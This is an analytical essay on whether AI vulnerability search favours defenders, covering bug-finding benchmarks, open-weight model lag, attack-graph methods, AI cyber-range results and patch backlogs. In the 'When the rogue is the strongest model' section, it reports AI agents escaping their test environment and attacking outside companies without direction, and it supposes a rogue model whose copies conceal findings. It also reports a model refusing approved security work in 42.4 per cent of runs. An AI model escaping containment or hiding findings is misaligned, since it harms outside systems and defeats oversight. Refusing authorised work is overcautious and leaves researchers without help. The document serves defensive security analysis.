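*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of $\lambda$ for AI models. In its experiments, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol searched twelve parts of Windows in compiled form. The model had a disassembler, which turns machine code into something more readable, and the symbols, which include the names programmers gave to functions. It found 70 distinct bugs per run on average, against 44 without the symbols and 23 without the disassembler. With both, it had found 46 by the halfway point, so removing the symbols roughly doubled the amount of searching needed to find the same number of bugs. That makes $\lambda$ about 2, although Kim and colleagues tried each removal only once, and removing the symbols made no clear difference outside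 the file-system drivers. Attackers can also get disassemblers, and often symbols, so this measures the value of information about a program more than an advantage that only defenders have.

*MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the value of source code directly by having five AI agents attack thirteen Android apps with and without it. An agent broke one of the app's security rules in 32.8 per cent of set-ups with the source and 28.8 per cent without it. The agents found 17 distinct vulnerabilities with the source and 12 without it, including two that they missed when they had the source. All thirteen apps are open source, so the models may have seen some of the code in training. If they did, the experiment understates the advantage of having the source.

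Compiled code gives little protection against a well-equipped AI agent. In *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries*, Lee, Kim and Zhang (2026) tested agents on Windows services with 64 vulnerable functions, without giving them the source code. Their own agent found all 64. Of the general-purpose coding agents, Codex found 61 and Claude Code found 49, while the best conventional analyser found at most 35. Proving that the flaws were real was harder. Their own agent produced a crash that a debugger could verify in 67.5 per cent of cases, but the general-purpose agents never did without the researchers' extra tools. In *CyberBinGym* (2026), agents that compared compiled programs from before and after a patch recovered the flaw in most cases but rarely turned it into a working exploit.

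Defenders have an advantage in confirming bugs if they already have good testing tools. In Shi, Lin and colleagues' *SWE-Test* (2026), models had to write inputs that would reach a chosen point in a program. They succeeded 36.4 per cent of the time with feedback on how close each attempt came, and 19.3 per cent without it. Mozilla built its AI search on its existing fuzzing system, and can check new finds against bug reports that it normally keeps private for months. An attacker can download Firefox's source and build similar tests, but has to start from scratch. However, much of Mozilla's system is for sorting reports and getting fixes to users, which an attacker doesn't need to do.

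A developer can also create an inside advantage by keeping a readable copy of a program and releasing a confusing one. Tian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection*, built a tool that does this automatically. For example, it makes a program strip suspicious characters from an input and quietly put them back later. The program behaves as before, but an AI agent that reads the first step may conclude that the input is safe. In tests on 40 real applications, four agents detected 52.0 to 60.7 per cent fewer vulnerabilities after the tool was applied. The modified programs passed all their tests and took 11 per cent longer to run.

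This works only if attackers can't get the original, which rules out open-source software, and attackers may learn to see through the tricks. It also hinders outside researchers who would have reported the bugs, which is the other half of Anderson's equivalence, that making code harder to attack also makes it harder for outsiders to repair.

Anderson expected real systems to depart from the ideal in both directions. Open source makes it easier for attackers to see which code is new, and new code has the most bugs. When someone publishes a new type of attack, looking for the weakness in Linux's source may be easy, while building tests for Windows may be laborious. But secrecy can also leave a system brittle. Few outsiders examined the processors that protect cash-machine PINs until researchers published the first attacks in late 2000. Many more attacks soon followed, and the technology became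 largely ineffective. A company may also fail to act on what it knows. One vendor that Anderson warned about a flaw spent the whole grace period before publication arguing over which department was to blame.

Records from 2026 suggest that software owners have benefited most from AI search so far. *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) compared vulnerability catalogue entries for January to October with those for the same months of 2025. Entries that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8 times, while those from third parties rose 1.6 times. However, few entries name the tool that found the bug. Two of the six largest contributors to the overall increase were Chrome and the Linux kernel, whose code is mostly public, so being able to test and fix the code may matter more than keeping it secret.

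The wholesaler has few of these advantages. Other people wrote its web server, its libraries and the software in its router, and the owner may not know which versions are running. An attacker who scans the network might quickly know more about it than the owner does. An inventory is the obvious remedy, but Lbath and colleagues found only advice supporting it, not measured results.

### Early access to the strongest models

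Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 only to selected partners, under Project Glasswing. OpenAI has its own access programme, Daybreak. Such programmes give defenders a lead until attackers get a model of similar ability, most likely an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. Once an open-weight model is released, its developer can't monitor its use or withdraw it, and users can remove its safeguards.

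The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated this lead in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched an Anthropic model from February on 70 short tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as an Anthropic model from the previous November. The other model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on the short tasks but did worse on the simulated attack than a non-frontier model released seven months earlier. The range of 4 to 7 months therefore slightly understates how far behind DeepSeek is.

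AISI cautioned that its results don't predict how quickly open-weight models will match Mythos Preview, which was an unusually large advance. On one test, an open-weight model nearly matched it after four months. GLM-5.3, released in August, produced working exploits for browser flaws in 12 per cent of 410 attempts, against 14 per cent for Mythos Preview, according to a comparison by Anthropic that Lbath and colleagues cite. They estimate that open-weight models typically lag by about eight months on twelve security benchmarks. The first documented case of an open-weight system finding real vulnerabilities unattended, with an expert's accuracy, came almost fourteen months after the first such case for any system. The actual lag may be shorter, because a case is documented only after someone has used the model and published the results.

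Open-weight models seem to lag further behind at finding unknown bugs. With the same output budget for each model, Kim and colleagues found 116 bugs with GPT-6 Sol and 56 with Claude Opus 5, but only 13 to 19 with each of three open-weight models. GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview at exploiting browser flaws, found 13.

But in three of the twelve Windows components, an open-weight model found more distinct bugs than Sol, so in each of these it must have found at least one bug that Sol missed. Sol might have found these bugs on a second attempt. Still, the middle claim requires the defender to find everything a rogue with a weaker model would find, and a defender can't assume that one search with the strongest model has done that.

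A four-month lead is useful if defenders can search their code and fix what they find in that time. Mozilla was ready because it had built its search system with older models and only had to swap in Mythos Preview. More than 100 people then contributed code to the effort. Many companies take about four months to fix a single reported bug.

Defenders could repeat this with each new model. Partners would search their code with the newest one, and by the time attackers had a similar model, most of the bugs it could find would be gone. This would protect only the code that partners search. The wholesaler would benefit from a safer browser or web server, but no partner is likely to search the code for the wholesaler's order page.

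Even defenders with access may not get the model's full help. In the *MobileCybench* experiment, Claude Opus 5 refused in 42.4 per cent of its runs, although the researchers had Anthropic's approval for security work. DeepSeek V4-Pro also refused occasionally, but complied when AISI repeated the request a few times.

### Pooling computing power

Defenders can pool their computing power when they all use the same software. Only one of them has to find a bug in Firefox or the Linux kernel, and a single fix then protects everyone who installs it. If defenders have a thousand times as much computing power as the rogue, they can do a thousand times as much searching on one shared program. If they divide that power equally among a million separate systems, each system gets a thousandth of what the rogue has, and the rogue can concentrate on one of them.

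*Offense at Scale*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' offensive abilities, describes how AI could expose small organisations to expert attackers. A software firm with 50 employees faces little risk from expert attackers today because they have more valuable targets, not because the firm is well defended. If AI makes expert work cheap, attackers no longer have to be so selective.

Small systems also need less searching, though. At the cost per line of depthfirst's FFmpeg search, searching 20,000 lines of a shop's own code would cost about $13. One search wouldn't find everything, but price is hardly the obstacle for the wholesaler, who needs someone to know that the search is worth doing, run it and fix what it finds.

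One problem with pooling is that defenders can leave the work to others. Anderson cited an analysis by the economist Hal Varian showing that when security depends on everyone's total effort, people contribute less than is best for the group. The dull parts of shared software may be neglected most. Anderson doubted that volunteers would examine Linux's smartcard drivers as closely as a hostile government might.

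He considered the reply that if bugs are scattered at random, an attacker gains nothing by concentrating on one part of the code. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, however, three components that read disk images accounted for 75 per cent of the bugs, and had about ten times as many faulty functions per thousand inspected as the other nine. Both defenders and attackers who know where bugs cluster can search there first.

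Extra computing power also yields more bugs when the model is better. Sol found 51 bugs in the first third of its budget, 22 in the second and 43 in the last. The open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 10, 7 and 2. It cost a twentieth as much to run, so a rogue could afford to run it for much longer, but these figures suggest that the extra time would turn up few more bugs unless the rogue changed its approach.

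### When the rogue is the strongest model

Defenders lose the lead they get from restricted access if the rogue is itself a frontier AI system. The rogue may even have the lead, because a model exists inside the laboratory before any outside defender can use it.

Something close to this happened in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape their test environment, then found and exploited other vulnerabilities in outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Lbath and colleagues report that the agents did this over days to weeks without human direction, and rate them at the highest level of their autonomy scale, a level they found only in systems not available outside the laboratory.

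The Windows experiment suggests how much a reversed lead could matter. If a rogue had Sol and the defenders had only DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with the same budgets as in the experiment, the rogue would find 116 bugs and the defenders 19. Even if the rogue's bugs included all 19 of the defenders', the defenders would have missed the other 97. Bengio worried about this kind of gap.

The gap would usually be smaller than that, because the laboratory has the same model as the rogue. The laboratory could run more copies of the model on the same code, and two searches by the same model should overlap more than searches by different models. But if the model is rogue because of a flaw in its training, the copies may share the flaw and conceal some of what they find. The laboratory would then have to rely on an older model that it trusts, and would again be searching with the weaker system.

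The rogue would also have fewer restrictions. Defenders need permission to search other people's systems, and their models sometimes refuse to help. The agents in July attacked outside companies without anyone's permission.

Irregular argues that the contest favours the side whose structural improvements accumulate, since each layer of defence reduces what the attacker gains from further effort. A rogue that appeared tomorrow would face software that defenders have been searching and strengthening for years. Irregular doesn't quantify this advantage, which would be smallest against a model that finds kinds of bugs the earlier searches couldn't.

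Defenders outside the laboratory could still have the advantage in inside knowledge and computing power, because a rogue model would not normally have another company's private source code and would need to obtain machines to run on. Inside the laboratory, the model might already have both. If engineers use it to write and review the laboratory's software, it can read the source code, and it is already running on the laboratory's machines.

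## Can the multi-step routes through a network be enumerated?

A rogue model running on a laboratory's machines would usually need several steps to reach its target, as human intruders do. In *A Host-Based Approach to Network Attack Chaining Analysis*, Ammann, Pamula and colleagues describe a chain of exploits as the typical way into a network, with each exploit setting up the next. Listing individual flaws therefore doesn't identify all the possible attacks, because two flaws may be harmless separately but serious together, and some steps require only a password left in a file, not a software flaw.

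### A network with three machines

Suppose the wholesaler has moved its customer records from the web server to a database on a separate machine, and the clerk's workstation is on the same office network. An attacker could take any of five steps:

- take control of the web server through a known flaw in an outdated program
- take control of the workstation by getting the clerk to open a malicious attachment
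- go from the web server to the database with the password that the order page uses
- go from the web server to the workstation through a shared folder of product photos
- go from the workstation to the database with a login that the clerk has saved there

An attack graph maps how steps like these chain into routes to a target. This one has a dot for the internet and one for each machine, with an arrow for each step. Three routes lead to the records. The attacker can go from the web server straight to the database, go from the web server to the workstation and then the database, or get into the workstation through the clerk's attachment and go from there to the database.

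No single fix blocks all three routes, but patching the web server and deleting the saved login would together remove at least one step from each. Two other pairs of fixes would also block every route on the map, but they are worse in practice. Patching the server and training the clerk works only if the clerk never makes a mistake. Removing both the saved login and the order page's password would stop the shop from taking orders. A scanner that checks each machine for known flaws would report the outdated program but might well ignore the saved login, which is on two of the three routes.

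### Every state of the network

Security teams used to draw attack graphs by hand. Longstaff and Wing (2004), in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*, call this impractical for graphs of more than a hundred nodes. Their report includes the automatic method that Oleg Sheyner and colleagues published in 2002. It uses a model checker, a program that checks whether a formal model of a system can ever break a stated rule. The rule might be that the attacker never gets administrator rights on the database machine. The model describes the network as a set of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the attacker controls the workstation. One complete set of answers is a state, and each attack step moves the network from one state to another.

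An ordinary model checker stops after finding one way to break the rule it is checking. Sheyner and colleagues modified one to return every way, and proved that the resulting graph contains every attack the network model allows.

Enumeration is difficult because each additional fact doubles the number of possible states. Twenty facts give $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576. Sheyner and colleagues' first example, with two target machines and four kinds of attack step, needed 91 facts and so had $2^{91}$ possible states, but an attacker could reach only 101 of them and the tool finished in about five seconds. When they doubled the number of target machines and kinds of attack step, the attacker could reach 6,190 states, and the tool took two hours to build a graph with 5,948 nodes and 68,364 arrows. Model checking took only five minutes of that, so better graph-building code would have helped. But the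 network still had only four machines, and a large company has thousands.

On a small network, the full graph can show a defender where to watch as well as what to fix. Sheyner and colleagues assigned each attack step an arbitrary chance of setting off an alarm. The intruder's best chance of reaching the database machine's controls undetected was 20 per cent, because after breaking into the other machine they could continue along a connection that no sensor covered. Adding a sensor on the database machine reduced this to 16 per cent, while adding one on the connection between the two machines reduced it to 2.5 per cent.

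### Facts in place of states

Also in 2002, Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik avoided the explosion in *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* by assuming that an attacker never loses any access or ability already gained. They call this assumption monotonicity. Because gaining one fact never rules out another, the graph needs only one node for each fact, not one for each combination of facts. With twenty facts, it has 20 fact nodes, where the earlier method might need more than a million states. For Sheyner's larger network, Ammann and his co-authors needed at most 229 nodes.

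Their algorithm starts with the facts that are true before the attack. It marks everything the attacker could gain from these in one step, then everything the attacker could gain from the enlarged set, and stops when a round adds nothing. On the wholesaler's network, the first round marks control of the web server and control of the workstation, and the second marks access to the database. With $A$ facts and $E$ possible steps, the running time grows no faster than

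$$A^2 \times E.$$

Doubling both numbers multiplies the work by at most eight. Going from 20 facts to 40 multiplies the number of possible states by about a million.

The monotonicity assumption isn't strictly true. Ammann and colleagues mention one attack that uses up a connection on an intermediate machine and another that repairs the flaw it used to get in. They argue that a clever attacker can work around such losses. A laboratory at their university had spent more than a year encoding exploits from penetration-testing courses and found none that fitted the assumption worse than these two. *Rule-Based Topological Vulnerability Analysis* objects that models based on monotonicity can't represent real-world situations.

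This objection matters less to a defender than to someone trying to predict what an attacker will do. A graph that ignores the attacker's losses may include routes that would fail in practice, but it won't omit a route that would work. It also ignores the chance that someone catches the attacker halfway, so it overstates the danger to a closely watched network.

The best-known tool of this kind is MulVAL, which reasons from facts and rules. One rule might be that an attacker who can reach a program with a certain flaw gains control of the machine it runs on. MulVAL applies its rules until nothing new follows, and stores each result to avoid deriving it again. According to *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023), each node in its graph stands for one logical conclusion, whereas a node in Sheyner's graph stands for the whole network. The same survey notes that such graphs have trouble with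 rules that contain a negation, such as a step that works only when no antivirus program is running, though a later extension handles these. *Attack Graph Obfuscation* (2019) reports that MulVAL's running time grows polynomially and that it scales well to thousands of machines. *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (2022) found 938 academic publications that mentioned MulVAL as of February 2022.

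### Cutting routes without listing them

A compact graph can contain an enormous number of routes. In a network of twenty machines in ten pairs, an attacker might have to take over one machine in each pair to reach the next. There are 20 facts to track (whether the attacker controls each machine), but $2^{10}$, or 1,024, routes. With a hundred machines in fifty pairs, there are more than a thousand trillion routes.

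Nobody could list all of those routes, but a defender can cut every one of them by securing both machines in any one pair. The number of combinations therefore favors the attacker less than it first appears to. If a defender knows all the individual steps, software can work out what they lead to and find a set of fixes that blocks every route.

Finding the smallest such set is harder. Longstaff and Wing's report proves that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every graph. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* shows that it is equivalent to minimum hitting set, a standard problem, and gives a fast approximate method with a guarantee on how far its answer can be from the best one.

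It is much easier to find a set of fixes in which every fix is necessary. The wholesaler could train the clerk, remove the order page's password and close the shared folder. Dropping any of these three would reopen a route, although a different set needs only two fixes. The method in Longstaff and Wing's report adds fixes one at a time until no route is left. As written, it can include an unnecessary fix, so a careful user would then try removing each one in turn. A defender usually wants the cheapest set more than the smallest, and one that costs slightly more than the cheapest is good enough.

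### What the graph leaves out

Sheyner proved that the graph contains every attack possible in the model of the network, but the model contains only what somebody put into it. *Extending Attack Graphs to Represent Cyber-Attacks in Communication Protocols* (2019) explains that MulVAL gets its inputs from network scanners and public catalogues such as the US National Vulnerability Database. Neither source includes flaws that nobody has published.

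A model of the network can easily include the use of a stolen password. Sheyner's example includes remote login as an attack step, although its usual use is legitimate. But no scanner can detect that the wholesaler's clerk uses the same password on a hobby forum that has leaked it. Modellers can add rules only for the human errors they think of, so they might include a clerk opening an attachment but miss the clerk reading a code out over the phone. A scan of the firm's own machines also won't show a route through a supplier whose updates the firm trusts.

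The inventory goes out of date. InformIT's *Proactive Intrusion Prevention and Response via Attack Graphs* presents a tool that maps every possible route into a network, but the paper also gives frequent network changes as one reason security work is prone to error. In the network of ten pairs, if the defender has secured both machines in one pair but forgotten an old test server that does the same job, that one server reopens 512 routes.

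In 2010, Lingyu Wang and colleagues proposed a partial way to account for unpublished flaws. Their measure, k-zero-day safety, assumes that any program an attacker can reach might have an unknown flaw. The value $k$ is the smallest number of different unknown flaws the attacker would need to reach the target. The defender doesn't have to know what the flaws are. The same flaw on several machines counts once, so two barriers that run the same software add only one to $k$. Computing $k$ exactly is hard in general, but checking whether it is above some small number is feasible.

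For the wholesaler, $k$ is zero at first, since the known steps are enough. Patching the server and deleting the saved login raises it to one, because an attacker with a new flaw in the web server could still use the order page's password. The owner could then put a small program between the web server and the database that releases only one order at a time. This adds a barrier on the route through the web server, but $k$ stays at one because the clerk may still open an attachment, which takes no unknown flaw, and from the workstation the attacker needs only a new flaw in the database software. $k$ rises to two only when the owner also blocks the workstation from connecting to the database.

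The number of zero-days an attacker would need is a better guide to a network's security than the number of known flaws, but it doesn't measure how hard each zero-day is to find. Needing two was a serious obstacle when each took an expert months to find, but it is a much smaller one for an attacker whose AI model can find dozens in a single search. The value of a second barrier also depends on whether an attacker who can get through one can usually get through the other.

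### Agents that try routes

A company can also find routes through a penetration test, in which testers try to break in with the owner's permission and report how far they got. AI agents can now do some of this work. An agent tries only a sample of the routes, whereas an attack graph maps them all. But each successful run proves that a route works, and the route may use a weakness that nobody had put in the graph's model.

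A failed run is much less informative. If an agent fails ten times in a row, and the runs are independent, it could still have a 26 per cent chance of succeeding each time, since

$$(1 - 0.26)^{10} \approx 0.05.$$

The owner would need about a hundred failures to bring that figure down to 3 per cent, and it would still apply only to that agent.

AISI tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, is the 32-step attack that AISI also used to compare open-weight models with closed ones. The attacker's goal, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), is to get sensitive data out of a protected internal database. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that human experts would need 20 hours to complete the attack. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it,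 succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten, so the seven unfinished attempts must have averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps across its attempts.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts each, two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The new checkpoint also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that range before, so this is better evidence of improvement. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, although The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* had earlier reported 2.

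A long chain of steps protects a network mainly against attackers who often fail at a step. A small gain in reliability at each step can double the number of completed attacks. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model that succeeded at 96.3 per cent of them would finish the range 30 per cent of the time, and one that succeeded at 98.4 per cent would finish it 60 per cent of the time.

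The test was also easier than a real attack. The models started with access to the network, so they didn't have to break in. Experts had built the range around a sequence of vulnerabilities, so a complete route was certain to exist. Nobody was defending the network, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

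### A network with no planted route

AISI's next major test, Zero Energy, addressed some of these limits. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate networks for office work, administration and research. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, including software that watches each machine for signs of attack. Nobody planted a route to the target, and according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, the NCSC's review found no complete route.

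In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both models had taken over the research network in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the totals as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had spent five months on the range. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, it had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

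The models had unintended help from a misconfigured router, which AISI's checks had missed. It let them reach internal systems from the start, though without any login. AISI had also switched off a built-in Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines had no security updates from September onwards. OpenAI's usual safeguards against misuse were off, and no security team was watching.

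The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of the models' ability, since larger budgets or better tools could improve it, but it is a less reasonable estimate of how they would do against a company whose staff respond to alarms. Peter Haigh of the NCSC, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, said the results did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

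Even with those reservations, Zero Energy is strong evidence against relying on a map of known routes. Its builders knew the network from the inside, had expert reviewers, and had far fewer machines to track than most companies do. They still missed at least one important thing, and the models found routes through the network that nobody had intended.

It also shows how quickly a clean test result can go out of date. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed in every attempt. A company that tested the same network with Sol that summer might have concluded that the network was safe, but by mid-November a model was on sale that succeeded in every attempt when run without its safeguards. A defender therefore has to repeat the test whenever better models appear or the network changes.

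At $168 a run, even the wholesaler can afford to repeat the attempt, provided that OpenAI or another developer lets the company use a model without the usual safeguards. Haigh estimates, according to Diario TI, that open-weight models, which need no such permission, will be capable of such a run during 2027. After each success, the owner can also add the newly discovered step to an attack graph to see what else that step leads to.

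## How long does a vulnerability stay open after it is found?

A new route that an AI agent discovers into the wholesaler's network stays open until somebody closes it. The remediation gap is the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its removal from the systems in use. Schneier expects AI search to favour defenders if they keep this gap short. Searching became much faster in 2026, but most of the work that follows a discovery did not.

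The PHP flaws show how long that work can take even when it is urgent. Calif found them in August, and the fix came out about ten weeks later, on 21 October. That day the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told organisations to patch at once, or to take affected systems offline if they couldn't. The NSA's classified network went down on 17 November, and CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* traces the failure to PHP patches. The agency was apparently still installing the fix on some of its systems four weeks after the warning.

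### From a report to an installed fix

A flaw in an open-source library that the wholesaler's web server uses would go through seven steps, and the wholesaler controls only the last.

| Step | Who does it | Effect of AI by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Triage: judge whether a report is right and how serious the flaw is | Maintainers, or a security firm working for the finder | Far more reports to judge |
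| Reproduction: trigger the flaw on demand | The finder or a maintainer | Faster where a model can write and run its own test |
| Patch: change the code | Maintainers | Faster drafts, which people still have to review |
| Testing: check that the change breaks nothing | Maintainers, then firms that use the library | Little evidence either way |
| Release: publish fixed versions, including older ones still in support | Maintainers | Little visible change |
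| Delivery: build the fixed library into other products | Distributors, device makers and software firms | Little visible change |
| Installation: run the fixed version | The system's owner | Little visible change |

A fix doesn't automatically reach the programs that contain the faulty code. Kumari (2026), in *AI makes finding open source flaws easier*, describes an IBM and Red Hat report on this problem. When the networking library Netty fixed 12 vulnerabilities in May 2026, every organisation using it still had to find its affected systems, test the new version and deploy it. The report also estimates the work needed to fix a hypothetical flaw in JAXB, a Java tool for exchanging data. It assumes that 285,000 applications would need attention and that fixing them separately would take 20 hours each, or 5.7 million engineering hours in total.

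### When reports arrive faster than people can read them

OpenSSL, the encryption library that contained the Heartbleed bug, received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025. That has since risen to as many as 70 a month, according to an Infosecurity Magazine article from inside the project. Over twelve months, a little over 400 reports led to 43 published vulnerabilities. The other nine in ten still took an engineer's time, sometimes more than a real vulnerability would have, because ruling out an exploit is often harder than confirming one.

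If $a$ reports arrive each month and a team can handle $h$, the backlog after $t$ months is

$$(a - h) \times t.$$

A team that can handle 30 a month and receives 70 is 240 behind after six months. If it takes reports in order, the next one to arrive waits eight months before anybody reads it. At OpenSSL's rate of one real vulnerability in ten reports, about 24 of the 240 are real, but the team doesn't know which. An AI assistant that doubled the team's speed would not be enough, since the backlog would still grow by ten a month. (The figures are an illustration. OpenSSL's 400 reports a year average about 33 a month, so 70 is a peak, and the project doesn't say how many it can handle.)

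A finder's severity ratings don't help a team much in deciding which reports to read first if nearly all the reports are rated high or critical. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings for vulnerabilities that both Anthropic's model Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that way.

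### Project Glasswing's found and fixed

Anthropic publishes the best public record of the whole process, with running totals for the flaws its models find in open-source software. Either one of six outside security firms checks a finding before it goes to the maintainers, or Anthropic reports it to them without that check. The May figures below come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), and The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month*. The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

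| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of reports patched doubled, but the number without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Between the two dates, Anthropic sent maintainers roughly 150 reports a week, and they patched about 23 a week. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the existing backlog.

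Findings also wait in a queue before they reach maintainers. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had gone on to maintainers by that route. Others had already reported some of the rest, but Anthropic says many are real bugs that it lacks the capacity to report. VulnCheck, a security research firm, estimated in June that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its backlog.

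Anthropic's figures probably understate the repairs. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, many reports are recent, and 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went out unchecked, so some will have been wrong. But Anthropic said in May that serious bugs take two weeks to patch on average, which is probably too optimistic. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious bugs reported by then, and if the average covers just those 75, it leaves out the slow cases.

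Outsiders have had trouble checking Anthropic's record. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it odd that almost none of the bugs had patches, and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. Anthropic has since published more, but Garrity of VulnCheck found only 202 fixed vulnerabilities in its detailed ledger when its dashboard listed 421. He also found 18 that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them, which is a sign of how long findings wait to be reported and how often other people find the same bugs.

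### What the record totals measure

VulnCheck counted 100,222 entries published in the CVE catalogue in 2026 by the afternoon of 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Both counts are far above the forecast from FIRST, an international association of security teams. It predicted about 59,000 for the year in Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026), though it thought 100,000 possible. In June it raised the estimate to 66,000.

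Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI search. Very little of it comes from Glasswing, since VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 entries, about half a per cent. Part of the increase also comes from old flaws that GitHub and VulnCheck had been adding to the catalogue, as Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) notes.

The big software companies' own updates have grown even faster. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in July, according to The Register, as cited in *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026). *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, puts the number at 642 and adds that Oracle fixed 1,449 that month, up from 309 a year earlier. Microsoft's November release fixed 1,235, compared with 63 in November 2025, according to Observer's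 *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026).

None of these totals measures how many flaws are still open. A catalogue entry often appears together with its fix, and a customer can install many Microsoft fixes as one update, so 1,235 fixes needn't take twenty times as much work as 63. FIRST expected teams that maintain code to have about twice as much work in 2026, but teams that patch running systems to have a steady load. But the Observer columnist, who works with technology executives, says their staff face larger monthly batches and more emergency fixes on top of their existing projects. Hendrix and Faler report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch bugs that Mythos had found. They also cite an article from 9 November in which Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, sees signs that the flood has peaked.

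The average number of published flaws open on a system at any time is the rate at which new ones are published multiplied by the average time its owner takes to fix them. If five flaws a month affect the wholesaler's server and the owner takes two months to fix each, ten are open on average. If AI search doubles the rate and the owner still takes two months to fix each, twenty are open. Attackers can look up these flaws once they are published, though the flaws were already in the server.

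### What a patch tells an attacker

A published patch alone can reveal the flaw it repairs. Suppose the library's maintainers add a line that rejects any file name longer than 255 characters. An attacker who compares the old version with the new one infers that the old version mishandles longer names. The attacker then sends such a name to a copy of the old version, watches what breaks, and tries to turn the failure into an exploit. Because of the patch, the attacker can search around one line instead of through the whole program. Every owner who hasn't installed the patch is exposed to any exploit the attacker develops.

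AI makes this kind of work easier, though the agents in the CyberBinGym tests rarely produced a working exploit. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can build exploits from such public clues, and that open-source projects therefore need to patch and release faster.

Some projects publish a security fix in their code, where attackers can find it, without releasing it to users. Developers usually repair the main branch of a program, the copy they are working on, and then have to copy the repair into the versions people run. In Bressers (2026), *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, describes well-known projects that never copied the repair across. The repair is in the public code history, often labelled with a security advisory number, while the latest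 release is still vulnerable. The maintainers usually knew they were fixing a security flaw, but they copy repairs by hand or have an automatic system that they forget to use. Nisimi says his scans have produced results "in the thousands", but this is not a verified count.

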